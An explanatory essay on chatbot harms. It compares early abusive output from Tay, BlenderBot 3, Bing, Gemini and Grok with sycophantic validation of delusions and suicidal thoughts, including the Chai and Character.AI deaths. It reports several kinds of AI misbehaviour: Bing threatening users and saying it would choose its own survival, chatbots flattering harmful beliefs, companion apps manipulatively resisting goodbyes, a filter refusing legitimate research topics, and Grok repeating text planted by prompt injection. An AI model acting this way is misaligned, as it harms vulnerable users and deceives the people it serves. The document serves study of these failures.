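# Harm from chatbots that validate vulnerable users, compared with the abusive output of early chatbots

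## Abusive chatbots, agreeable chatbots and the claim that one failure replaced the other

Around 2022, the best-known failure of chatbots built on large language models was abuse, which included insults to users, slurs and false accusations against real people. From 2023, and especially in 2025, journalists, families and lawyers described another failure, in which chatbots agreed with users' delusions, wishes to die or dangerous plans. Together, these reports suggest a simple story in which agreement replaced abuse and has done more harm.

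Two exchanges show the difference between abusive and agreeable replies. In November 2024, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan was using Gemini, Google's chatbot, for homework about the problems of ageing adults. Gemini wrote, "You are not special, you are not important, and you are not needed," and ended its reply by asking him to die. Google told CBS News that the reply was nonsensical and broke its policies (*Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*). In April 2025, someone told ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that they had stopped their medication and left their family, who they said had made radio signals come through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists this among the failures of a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days. The message may not have come from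 a real patient, as VentureBeat attributes it to a commentary account on X, often critical of AI, which wrote it as an example prompt.

Gemini's reply is abusive whoever reads it, and nothing in a homework question could excuse it. ChatGPT's sentence sounds kind on its own. To see the fault in it, a reader has to go back to the user's message, recognise a possible symptom of psychosis and know that stopping medication can be dangerous. The commentary account wrote its message to make this easy. If the message had described a more ordinary suspicion, such as a brother-in-law opening the user's post, even a careful reader could not have told whether the chatbot had comforted someone in real trouble or reinforced a delusion.

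Software that screens for toxicity can also miss harmful agreement. The 2025 study *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* examined about 3,900 exchanges with Comment Robert, a chatbot that replies uninvited to posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. The researchers ran Robert's replies through Google's Perspective API, which estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic or insulting, and the average scores were low. They then read a sample by hand, concentrating on users who had reacted with distress, and found jokey replies that went along with talk of self-harm. The exchanges came from a group calling itself the Robert Victims Alliance, so they don't show how often Robert did this.

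Users may not notice sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a small study of novices solving problems with chatbots, one of them sycophantic, 12 of 24 participants reported no difference between the chatbots. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) points out that other people are rarely present to notice a sycophantic reply, whereas the Michigan student's sister was sitting next to him.

### The basic terms

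Toxic output is chatbot text that is insulting, hateful, threatening or defamatory on its face. Defamation fits this definition slightly less well because a reader may have to check that an accusation is false, but the accusation itself is visible in the text.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Agreeing with a correct statement is not sycophancy. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope for reassurance; the reply moves toward that cue; and the move makes the reply less truthful, for instance by leaving out a correction or caveat. In one of their examples, a user says that an adviser is overreacting and that the introduction to a paper is surely good enough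 for a top conference. A reply that calls the adviser too cautious and advises against much revision is sycophantic, because the chatbot has no grounds for that certainty, while a reply that names some strengths and suggests checking for reviewers' objections is not.

Three annotators who applied the test to 48 items did not always agree. Their agreement on the final label was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was lowest, at 0.46, on whether the user had given a cue.

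Sycophancy is easiest to see where there is a fact to check. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and a chatbot that agrees is wrong too. Sycophancy is harder to see in personal matters, where there is no correct answer to check against. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term social sycophancy for replies that affirm the user's actions, perspective or self-image. Such a reply can flatter users while contradicting them, as when a user writes that they think they did something wrong and the chatbot replies that their actions make sense.

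Sycophantic validation is sycophancy that endorses a harmful belief, feeling or plan. ChatGPT's praise for the radio-signals message is an example, while praise for a dull essay is ordinary sycophancy.

A vulnerable user is someone whom validation is more likely to harm, for instance because of age, mental illness, crisis or isolation. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions of ChatGPT from the second half of 2025. They found that users considered people who were isolated, mentally unwell or without supportive friends or family to be most at risk of dependence. Validation may also affect people outside these groups. When Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot, the participants became more certain that they had been right, and the effect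 barely varied with personality, demographics or attitudes to AI. The researchers deliberately chose low-stakes conflicts, so their result does not establish who is at risk of more serious harm.

A delusion is a fixed belief that does not change in response to contrary evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from the DSM, the American diagnostic manual of psychiatry. The types of delusion in the DSM include persecutory (someone is plotting against me), grandiose (I have a unique gift or mission) and erotomanic (someone is in love with me). One message cannot show that a belief is fixed, so a log can suggest a delusion without establishing it. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which user and chatbot strengthen each other's false claims.

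AI psychosis is a press label, not a diagnosis, for psychosis or delusions that appear or worsen with chatbot use. Psychosis is a serious distortion of reality, mainly involving delusions or hallucinations. Many of the reported cases involve delusions alone, so Moore and colleagues write "AI delusions" instead. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, keep the popular label but use it descriptively and make no claim about cause. Their caution is sensible, because the label makes it easy to assume that AI caused the psychosis.

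### What sycophantic validation leaves out

Empathy is the behaviour most easily mistaken for validation. An empathetic answer to the radio-signals message would acknowledge that the situation sounds frightening and lonely, without confirming that the signals are real. According to *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), clinicians do something similar in a crisis. They draw out what the patient believes and how it affects them, and sometimes question the belief, but they do not confirm it. OpenAI's published rules for its models, quoted by Georgetown Law, allow the assistant to empathise with why a user might think something but forbid it to change its stance just to agree. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models optimised for well-being, describes frightened users asking about strange experiences. The chatbot kept affirming their interpretation, and they came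 to treat ordinary supportive phrases as evidence that it was true.

A chatbot can in principle be warm without agreeing falsely, but the two are hard to separate in practice. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought out affirming replies and valued them as emotional support. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that the warmer models were also more sycophantic. Removing every affirming phrase may therefore take away something useful, while training for warmth may also produce false agreement.

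Giving harmful information on request is a separate failure, because a chatbot can supply dangerous instructions without endorsing anything. One Reddit user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT agreed with everything, but the example they gave was that it had provided illness statistics without asking any questions. The statistics may well have hurt the user, but the reply as described endorsed no belief. The remedies also differ. A company can block topics to limit harmful information, but this works less well against agreement, which can occur on almost any topic.

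A chatbot fails by omission when a user shows signs of crisis and it mentions no doctor, crisis line or friend. This failure is separate from endorsement, since a chatbot can recommend a doctor and still confirm a user's belief that their family is plotting, or dispute the plot and never mention a doctor. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a scheme for testing chatbots as counsellors, tries to separate such failures into roles. Its "perpetrator" abuses the client, its "facilitator" reinforces hostility that the client began, and its "enabler" merely fails to interrupt. Yet in the sample line for the enabler, the counsellor agrees that the client's boss deserves to die, which is endorsement by any ordinary reading. Real conversations mix these failures at least as much.

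### How a company makes a chatbot

Engineers first train a model on an enormous quantity of text by having it repeatedly predict the next fragment of a passage. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. Nobody labels the text as polite or true. The resulting base model continues a passage in the manner of its sources, which can include forum quarrels as well as encyclopaedias.

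OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stages of training. The company first trains the model further on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, the company rates them, and an update makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. Human-feedback training, often called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), adjusts a model toward the answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate higher. People cannot rate every answer that training produces, so a company collects a limited number of human ratings and trains a second model, called the preference model, to predict them. That model then scores the answers.

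OpenAI combines several scores, which it calls reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each score can change which answers training favours. In an invented example, the total reward is correctness plus half of user approval. An honest answer with 1.0 for correctness and 0.4 for approval earns 1.2, and a flattering one with 0.5 and 1.0 earns 1.0, so training favours honesty. If approval counts in full, the honest answer earns 1.4 and the flattering one 1.5, so training starts to favour flattery, although no one asked for it.

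Human-feedback training may connect the abusive and agreeable failures. It should reduce insults, because few raters reward them, but it may also encourage agreement, which raters often like. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, and experiments on preference models found a similar tendency. Companies also use filters and pre-launch tests, but these mostly target problems other than excessive agreement. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that the safety tests able to block a launch focused mainly on harm by malicious users. Such tests could miss a chatbot that validates someone who has stopped taking medication and wants to be believed.

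### Three claims in one

The claim that a less obvious but more harmful failure replaced abusive chatbot output has three parts: toxic output declined, sycophantic validation grew, and this validation does more harm. Any of them could be true while the others are false.

To show that toxic output has declined, one needs its rate, such as abusive replies per million, for older and newer chatbots under comparable conditions. Newspaper stories can't establish this, because editors lose interest once insults from chatbots are no longer news. Raw counts are misleading in the other direction, because growing use can hide a falling rate. If use grows a hundredfold and the rate falls to a tenth, there are ten times as many insults. It also matters whether users provoked the abuse or, like the Michigan student, met it while doing homework. His case proves that abusive output continued after 2022,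 but one case can't establish a rate.

Growth in sycophantic validation is harder to establish because researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists some of the measures in use: agreement with factual errors, endorsement of a user's conduct in a quarrel, support for existing political views, and failure to challenge how a user frames a problem. A score on one is a poor guide to scores on the others. Showing growth would require running the same test on models of different ages, preferably in long conversations. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, but that result does not show how the chatbots of 2022 would have scored.

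A wave of reports won't settle whether one failure replaced the other either. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions. Monthly views of his article rose from about 100 to over 1,300 after April 2025, The Decoder reported, which is a sign of greater attention. People had also begun to use chatbots differently. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was seeing more people seek deeply personal advice than even a year earlier, so the opportunities for harmful validation may have increased even if the models' behaviour had stayed the same.

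The claim about harm needs the most evidence. Some people develop psychosis or die by suicide whether or not they talk to a chatbot. The base rate is how often this happens in a population, whatever the cause, and attributable harm is the part that would not have happened without the chatbot. To estimate attributable harm, researchers would have to compare heavy users with similar people who are not heavy users and follow both groups over time, because the influence can run either way. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* considers it equally plausible that psychiatric vulnerability leads to intensive chatbot use, which then worsens the illness. Augustin and colleagues add that no reported case has established a causal relationship and that nobody knows how many intensive users come to no harm. Researchers would need to study toxic output the same way, and it could hurt vulnerable people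 too. The Michigan student's sister told CBS News that such a message might push someone over the edge if they were alone and already considering self-harm.

Even with good figures, "more harm" can mean two things. Total harm is the number of people harmed, weighted by how badly, and harm per user is that total divided by the number of users. If an early chatbot had one million users and 100 came to serious harm, while a later one had 800 million users and 8,000 did, total harm would be 80 times greater for the later chatbot, but the risk to each user would have fallen from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. The case numbers are invented, but 800 million is roughly the weekly ChatGPT audience that Augustin and colleagues cite. A health ministry would care most about total harm. Someone deciding whether a lonely fourteen-year-old should have a chatbot needs the risk per user among similar children,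 because an average over 800 million people could hide a much higher risk in a small group.

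## Chatbots that insulted and slandered, from BlenderBot 3 to Grok

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. Users soon taught it to post racist and homophobic remarks, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta's latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022). Two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for "the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016).

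In December 2020, the South Korean company Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users within weeks. Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021, after users published its hostile remarks about lesbians and other minorities. The company had also trained Lee Luda on private messages submitted to its dating-advice app, which wronged some people who had never used the chatbot. South Korea's privacy regulator later fined the company.

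### BlenderBot 3, Galactica and Bing

Meta released BlenderBot 3 on 5 August 2022. Like its predecessor, BlenderBot 2, it could search the internet and had a long-term memory, but its language model was about 58 times as large. Only adults in the United States could use the public demo. They had to accept that the chatbot might make offensive remarks and promise not to provoke such remarks.

Offensive replies from BlenderBot 3 circulated within a weekend. In a screenshot posted by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, the chatbot described Jews as "overrepresented among America's super rich", Fortune (2022) reported. Other screenshots showed it giving contradictory opinions about Donald Trump and claiming to be a Christian. By Monday, Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, had called the replies painful to see and defended public demos as necessary for building better chatbots. In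 ABC 17 News' *It didn't take long for Meta's new chatbot to say something offensive*, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of language models, advised people not to take such systems seriously because they do not understand the world they talk about.

Meta kept the demo running and published figures, which is unusual among these cases. Meta AI's post *BlenderBot 3* (2022) drew on feedback from a quarter of participants, covering 260,000 chatbot messages. Users flagged 0.11% of the messages as inappropriate, or about 286, and 1.36% as nonsensical, about twelve times as many. The post's original text, published at launch, gave a figure of 0.16% for rude or inappropriate replies.

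Both figures depend on users choosing to click. A user who had gone looking for an offensive reply might post a screenshot rather than report it, and a user who shared the stereotype about Jews would have had no reason to object. The true rate was probably higher than 0.11%. Meta later released a larger set of conversations from users who had agreed to share them. ParlAI's *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* describes about 6.2 million messages and more than 155,000 items of feedback, or roughly one for every 40 messages. Even at a rate of 0.11%, if half of the 6.2 million messages came from the chatbot, about 3,400 of its messages would have been inappropriate.

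Galactica, Meta's other failure of 2022, is a weaker example of an abusive chatbot. Meta opened a public demo of the language model, which was built for scientists, on 15 November. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, announced that people could type in a text and receive a paper with relevant references. Users found that Galactica also produced false information in a convincing scientific style. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, called the result "alarmingly plausible nonsense". The developers paused the demo on 17 November, and LeCun complained that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it". They kept the models available to researchers.

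Reporters disagreed about whether Galactica was racist as well as unreliable. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) credited it with avoiding the bigotry of many public chatbots. *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022), an Ars Technica article reposted by Creative Collaboration, reported that users who deliberately tested its limits got racist text from it. Meta had tried to prevent abuse, though clumsily. According to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*, the demo's content filter rejected requests for text on racism and on AIDS, both of which scientists have good reason to study.

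The false science was the more serious fault, and readers could not tell from the wording that it was false. In that respect, Galactica was closer to the agreeable chatbots of 2025 than to Tay. Scientists could check its claims against their own fields, which helps explain why the criticism came within days.

The last prominent case of this period was the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which opened to a limited group of testers in February 2023. Marvin von Hagen, a German student, published some of its confidential instructions. When he later asked the chatbot about himself, it called him a potential threat and wrote that it would probably choose its own survival over his. It also told Seth Lazar, a philosopher, that it could blackmail and ruin him. The chatbot had no means of carrying out these threats, but both exchanges soon spread online.

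Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could push Bing into a tone the company had not intended, and that the model sometimes mirrored the tone of the questions. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation. Accounts of delusional spirals also describe long conversations and mirroring, but there the tone is affectionate or admiring. Bing's testers could see immediately that something had gone wrong, and they could convince others with a screenshot.

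### How researchers measured toxicity

Screenshots cannot show how often a model produces abuse. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) had already built a test to measure this, *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with equal numbers from four levels of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half. A model continued each first half 25 separate times, writing up to 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) each time. The researchers scored the continuations with the Perspective API, the software also used to score Comment Robert's replies on Weibo, and counted a continuation as toxic if it scored at least 0.5 out of 1. Toxic here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion.

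Their main result was the chance that a model would write at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. For GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, the chance was 87% after a toxic opening and 50% after a harmless one. The 50% is the chance over all 25 attempts, not the share of replies that were toxic. If every harmless opening carried the same risk, the chance on each attempt would be about 2.7%, the value of p for which (1 − p)^25 = 0.5.

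The researchers found 327 openings that drew at least one extremely toxic continuation (a score of 0.9) from every model they tested. Many of these openings were toxic themselves, but some were innocuous and stopped at an opening quotation mark or in the middle of a phrase such as "full of".

Blocking a list of swearwords in GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, reduced the chance that it would continue a harmless opening with toxic text only from 48% to 43%. Further training on non-toxic text reduced it to 23%. Models therefore seem to learn abuse from their training text as a style of writing, and most of it remains when the worst words are blocked.

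The scores are least reliable for the less obvious kinds of toxic output. Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity detectors rely heavily on particular words. The detectors overrate text that mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", and text in African American English. They may also underrate a stereotype in polite language. BlenderBot 3's remark about wealthy Jews contains no swearword or insult. The software also can't check facts, so a false accusation of fraud in calm legal prose might score lower than a joke with a swearword. Three of the researchers judged 100 passages by GPT-2 themselves and agreed with the software on 80%, compared with 88% for passages from the web.

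Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same openings to test whether human-feedback training made GPT-3 less toxic. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on example answers and rankings from about 40 contractors to make the InstructGPT models. When prompted to be respectful, the InstructGPT models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3.

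Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared in both the software's scores and people's ratings. When the researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. InstructGPT was also no less biased than GPT-3 on two sets of sentence pairs that researchers use to detect stereotypes.

The training had made the model better at following instructions, whether to be kind or cruel. This qualifies the claim that toxic output declined. A company can make its chatbot more polite by telling it to be, but another company or a determined user can make a similar model less polite. The same training can also encourage a model to agree with its user.

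The 25% figure, often cited as evidence that human-feedback training succeeded, is modest and covers one family of models under one instruction. The researchers also used a disproportionate number of toxic openings, so their absolute rates are higher than an ordinary user would encounter. If chatbots became much more polite after 2022, other measures probably contributed. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), an NPR report, OpenAI had started employing large numbers of often low-paid workers to remove toxic content from training data.

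### Gemini and Grok

Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that toxic output was a chronic problem with chatbots, and events since 2023 support him. Gemini told a Michigan student to die despite having filters against disrespectful and dangerous replies. Some Reddit users suspected that someone had manipulated Gemini into writing the message. The student said he had done nothing to incite it, and Google did not answer specific questions from CBS News about whether such manipulation was possible. The company said it had taken action to prevent similar replies.

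Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, produced a series of abusive posts on 8 July 2025. It called itself "MechaHitler", named Hitler as the person best suited to deal with Jews and repeated stereotypes about them. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape narratives. Anyone on X could read these replies, whereas BlenderBot 3's offensive messages stayed in private chats until someone posted them. xAI stopped Grok's text replies that day. Poland planned to report the company to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok.

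xAI later apologised and explained what had gone wrong. Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts*, treats the explanation as an official statement rather than something Grok generated. According to xAI, an update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. One told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging. Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply. These lines, xAI said, led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown, including hate speech in the same thread. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported.

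If xAI was right, Grok's abuse came partly from agreeing too readily with users. A chatbot that mirrors its users will write hate speech for a neo-Nazi, which other people notice at once. It might also confirm a frightened user's belief that the neighbours are spying, and other people would probably never hear about it. Abuse and excessive agreement are therefore more closely related than the idea of one replacing the other implies.

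xAI's explanation does not account for everything, however. Some of the antisemitic replies came without any provocation, according to Engadget. NPR's reporting also pointed to a different instruction, which xAI had added the previous weekend and removed on 8 July. It told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. This line was not among the three that xAI blamed, though one of those was similar and told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concluded that both the instructions and the material Grok draws on had probably played a role.

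Two months earlier, in May 2025, Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial and repeatedly brought up a false claim of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that guide a chatbot's replies. In both May and July, xAI attributed the failure to instructions written for Grok rather than to anything the model had learned from the web.

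In March 2026, users asked Grok for "vulgar" posts about football clubs, and it responded with abuse about fatal disasters. It falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster, in which 97 fans died, although inquests had found in 2016 that the victims were unlawfully killed. Sky News also found profane Grok posts attacking Islam and Hinduism, as Carroll reported in *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (2026). British MPs questioned an X executive about the posts, Liverpool and Manchester United complained, and X began an investigation, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's X probes offensive posts by xAI's Grok chatbot* (2026).

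The safeguards were inconsistent. Sky Sports noticed that some requests for vulgar comments got no reply, which suggested that xAI might have blocked certain terms. But when a Celtic-branded account asked Grok for abuse about Rangers, Celtic's Glasgow rivals, and told it not to hold back, Grok blamed Rangers for the 1971 Ibrox stadium disaster. X had removed only some of the posts by 9 March, according to Inside World Football's *Grok's offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned*.

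In August 2026, users got Grok to post abuse by putting false accusations against Musk and calls for his killing into their own profiles, then asking it to repeat the profile text, which it did in public replies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* describes this as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions or hostile text in material that a chatbot processes. Because Grok was copying text rather than composing it, the episode shows a security weakness more than a tendency to insult.

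Users asked for most of the abuse in March and August, so these incidents are poor evidence of what people encounter in ordinary conversations. But the people Grok wrote about had not asked for anything, and a bereaved family in Liverpool could come across a post about Hillsborough that a stranger had requested. Most of the recent cases also involve a single chatbot, Grok, which replies publicly on a network where people enjoy provoking it, so they may reflect xAI's choices more than chatbots in general.

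Unprovoked abuse has probably become rarer since 2022. Cleaner training data, filters and human-feedback training all tend to reduce it, and mainstream chatbots now reach hundreds of millions of people with few published cases like the Gemini message. But private abuse may go unreported, and the reports about Grok do not include the number of ordinary replies it wrote on the same days, so they provide no recent rate to compare with Meta's 0.11%. Meta's figure is also limited because it relied on volunteers clicking a button.

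### Who was hurt

These incidents attracted much publicity, but the documented harm to identifiable people is limited. The Michigan student told CBS News that the Gemini message had scared him for more than a day, and his sister described feeling panic. Both recovered enough to talk to reporters, and he was not alone when the message arrived.

In its July 2025 posts, Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot of a video, tagged an X account as hers and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the recent Texas floods. It then drew attention to the Jewish surname on the account. NPR found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok from as early as 2021, four years before the floods, and the account seemed to have nothing to do with the woman. Grok had therefore exposed both the woman and the account's owner to hostility. The account later disappeared from X, but it is unclear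 whether its owner closed it because of Grok.

A chatbot can also defame people without their knowledge by repeating a false accusation in a private conversation with an employer or neighbour, and the damage is hard to prove. In 2023, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025. The journalist had not believed the claim, though an employer might, and Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

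Some of the most serious allegations about Grok concern images, which fall outside the definition of toxic output used here. Britain's privacy regulator opened an investigation after reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of others, including children, without their consent, according to Reuters' *X investigating "racist and offensive" posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026). Here too, the system reportedly harmed other people by doing what its users asked.

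Degrading stereotypes rarely have a single victim, so they seldom lead to a complaint or a lawsuit. Research on hate speech by people gives some idea of their possible effects. In *Prevalence and Psychological Effects of Hateful Speech in Online College Communities* (2019), Saha, Chandrasekharan and De Choudhury analysed about six million Reddit comments from 174 college communities. They compared people exposed to hateful comments with similar people who had not been exposed, and found that exposure led to more expressions of stress. Some people were affected much more than others, so users can be vulnerable to abuse as well as to agreement.

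The study inferred stress from what people wrote, and the hateful comments came from people rather than chatbots. Its findings probably apply best to posts like Grok's, which appear on a public feed among human hate speech and look much like it, and less well to a private message like Gemini's. An insult from a machine might hurt less because no person meant it, or more because the machine had seemed helpful until then.

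None of the cases above ended in a reported death, unlike some of the cases involving companion chatbots. That does not prove that toxic output is harmless. Families and lawyers can search one person's chat history for the messages that came before a suicide, but nobody keeps a similar record of the many small injuries that a stereotype may cause to people who read it.

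## Companion chatbots and the deaths linked to Chai and Character.AI

In March 2023, a Belgian woman told the newspaper La Libre that her husband had died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversation with a chatbot called Eliza. He was in his thirties, had two children and had become increasingly anxious about climate change. Eliza was the default character on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots with invented personalities or create their own. His widow believed that without those conversations he would still be alive.

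According to press reports, Eliza had encouraged him to sacrifice himself to stop climate change. If so, the chatbot treated a despairing idea as a worthwhile plan, a very dangerous form of sycophantic validation. His widow's belief that the chatbot caused his death is harder to assess, because no one can know what would have happened without the app.

Chai Research, the company behind the app, built a chatbot that people grew attached to without the resources of Google or OpenAI. It made Eliza's language model by further training GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had released for anyone to use. Chai later switched to its own models, trained on user feedback.

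After the death, Chai added a notice below the chat when users raised potentially unsafe subjects. A reporter for Vice then explicitly asked the chatbot for help with suicide, and it still supplied very harmful content. In that exchange, the chatbot failed to withhold dangerous information, which is different from agreeing with a user. In September 2024, Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, told a companion he had created on Chai that he was tired of living, and he wrote that it had encouraged him.

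Each of these tests covered one person's experience of the app, but in March 2026 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, published findings about the company's general practice. According to the regulator, when Chai detected that someone was writing about self-harm, it did not refer that person to a support service. The company also took no steps against people below its own minimum age.

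### Did harmful agreement come second?

Companion chatbots were already in use while abuse was still the best-known chatbot failure. The Canadian writer Sheila Heti published her conversations with Eliza in 2022, the year Meta released BlenderBot 3 and Galactica. Character.AI, the best-known companion service, opened to the public on 16 September 2022, six weeks after BlenderBot 3. The widow spoke out about a month after Bing's chatbot threatened its testers.

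The two deaths at the centre of the lawsuits against Character.AI happened in November 2023 and February 2024, before Gemini told the Michigan student to die. The lawsuits began in October 2024. This suggests that the public learned about abusive output and harmful validation one after the other, although the two overlapped. BlenderBot 3's offensive replies reached the press within a weekend because users wanted to show them off. People who confide in a companion chatbot have no such motive, and in these cases the public heard about the conversations only after a death.

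The Chai case shows that harmful agreement occurred before the ChatGPT update of April 2025 and did not require the most advanced models. It cannot show how common the problem was in early 2023. Early users also noticed other faults. Heti found Eliza, like most of the other bots on the site, "primarily interested in sex".

### What a companion chatbot is for

A companion chatbot is one that a company offers as a friend, partner or character rather than as a tool. On Character.AI, a user creates a character by writing a description, a greeting and, optionally, sample conversations that show how it should talk. Other people can then chat with it. The characters include Socrates, Hamlet, language tutors and self-styled counsellors, according to *Character.AI* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. The report contrasts the company's investment in entertainment and emotional bonds with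 ChatGPT's origins as an assistant.

Users can rate each of a character's replies from one to four stars. The ratings mainly affect that character, but they also influence how the whole service chooses replies. This resembles the human-feedback training that rewards agreement, except that the raters are the users in the conversation. A lonely user who gives four stars to a declaration of love makes similar declarations more likely.

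Active users spent an average of two hours a day talking to Character.AI's chatbots, according to *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*, a Reuters report published by CNA. The company earned money from advertisements and subscriptions, so it had a reason to want long conversations. Chai had a similar incentive, and in 2023 it opened a platform where outside developers could submit models and win cash prizes based on how well the models engaged users.

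A chatbot can be engaging without being agreeable. In 2025, researchers at Harvard Business School found that five of six companion apps, including Chai, answered users' goodbyes with emotionally manipulative messages, which work against the user's stated wish to leave. Role-play makes it harder to tell whether hostile output is a malfunction, because a user may ask for a jealous lover or a cruel villain. An insult from a homework assistant is plainly a malfunction, but an insult from a villain may be what the user asked for. Even then, a distressed child may take it personally.

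### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. For months he had talked to chatbots on Character.AI, especially one named after Daenerys Targaryen, a character in *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the service; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas; and Google.

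Garcia alleged that the chatbots drew her son into emotional and sexual role-play, that some characters posed as therapists and that the company designed the service to be addictive. She also alleged that the company neither notified a parent nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). According to the lawsuit, he felt he had fallen in love with the Daenerys chatbot. The company has said it takes safety seriously, and it removed that chatbot and several related ones.

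Accounts of the lawsuit differ on what the chatbot did when he talked about suicide. In *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the Illinois Attorney General wrote that it had allegedly "reinforced his suicidal thoughts". Reuters went further, reporting that a chatbot had allegedly encouraged him to kill himself, in a story NDTV republished as *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"*. The Los Angeles Times mentions only the failure to offer help. Reinforcing or encouraging suicidal thoughts would be sycophantic validation, while failing to offer help is an omission. A trial would have examined the messages in order and settled which description was fair.

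Character Technologies based part of its defence on free speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the power of courts to punish speech, and it protects novels and films even when they upset people. If a chatbot character's lines count as speech in the same way, a court would struggle to hold the company responsible for them. This argument is harder to make because no person composed the lines or chose to send them to a particular boy.

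Families can partly avoid the free-speech question by treating the app as a defective product, because a missing age check or warning is a design fault whatever the characters write. This works less well for the claim that a chatbot reinforced suicidal thoughts. That claim is the closest to sycophancy, but it is also the most exposed to a free-speech defence because it concerns the meaning of the chatbot's words.

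The defence did not end the case, but the parties settled in January 2026 and Judge Conway, in Orlando, then dismissed it. According to The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026), the settlement could prevent clear rulings on when AI companies are liable for what their models write. No court has found that Character.AI caused Sewell Setzer's death.

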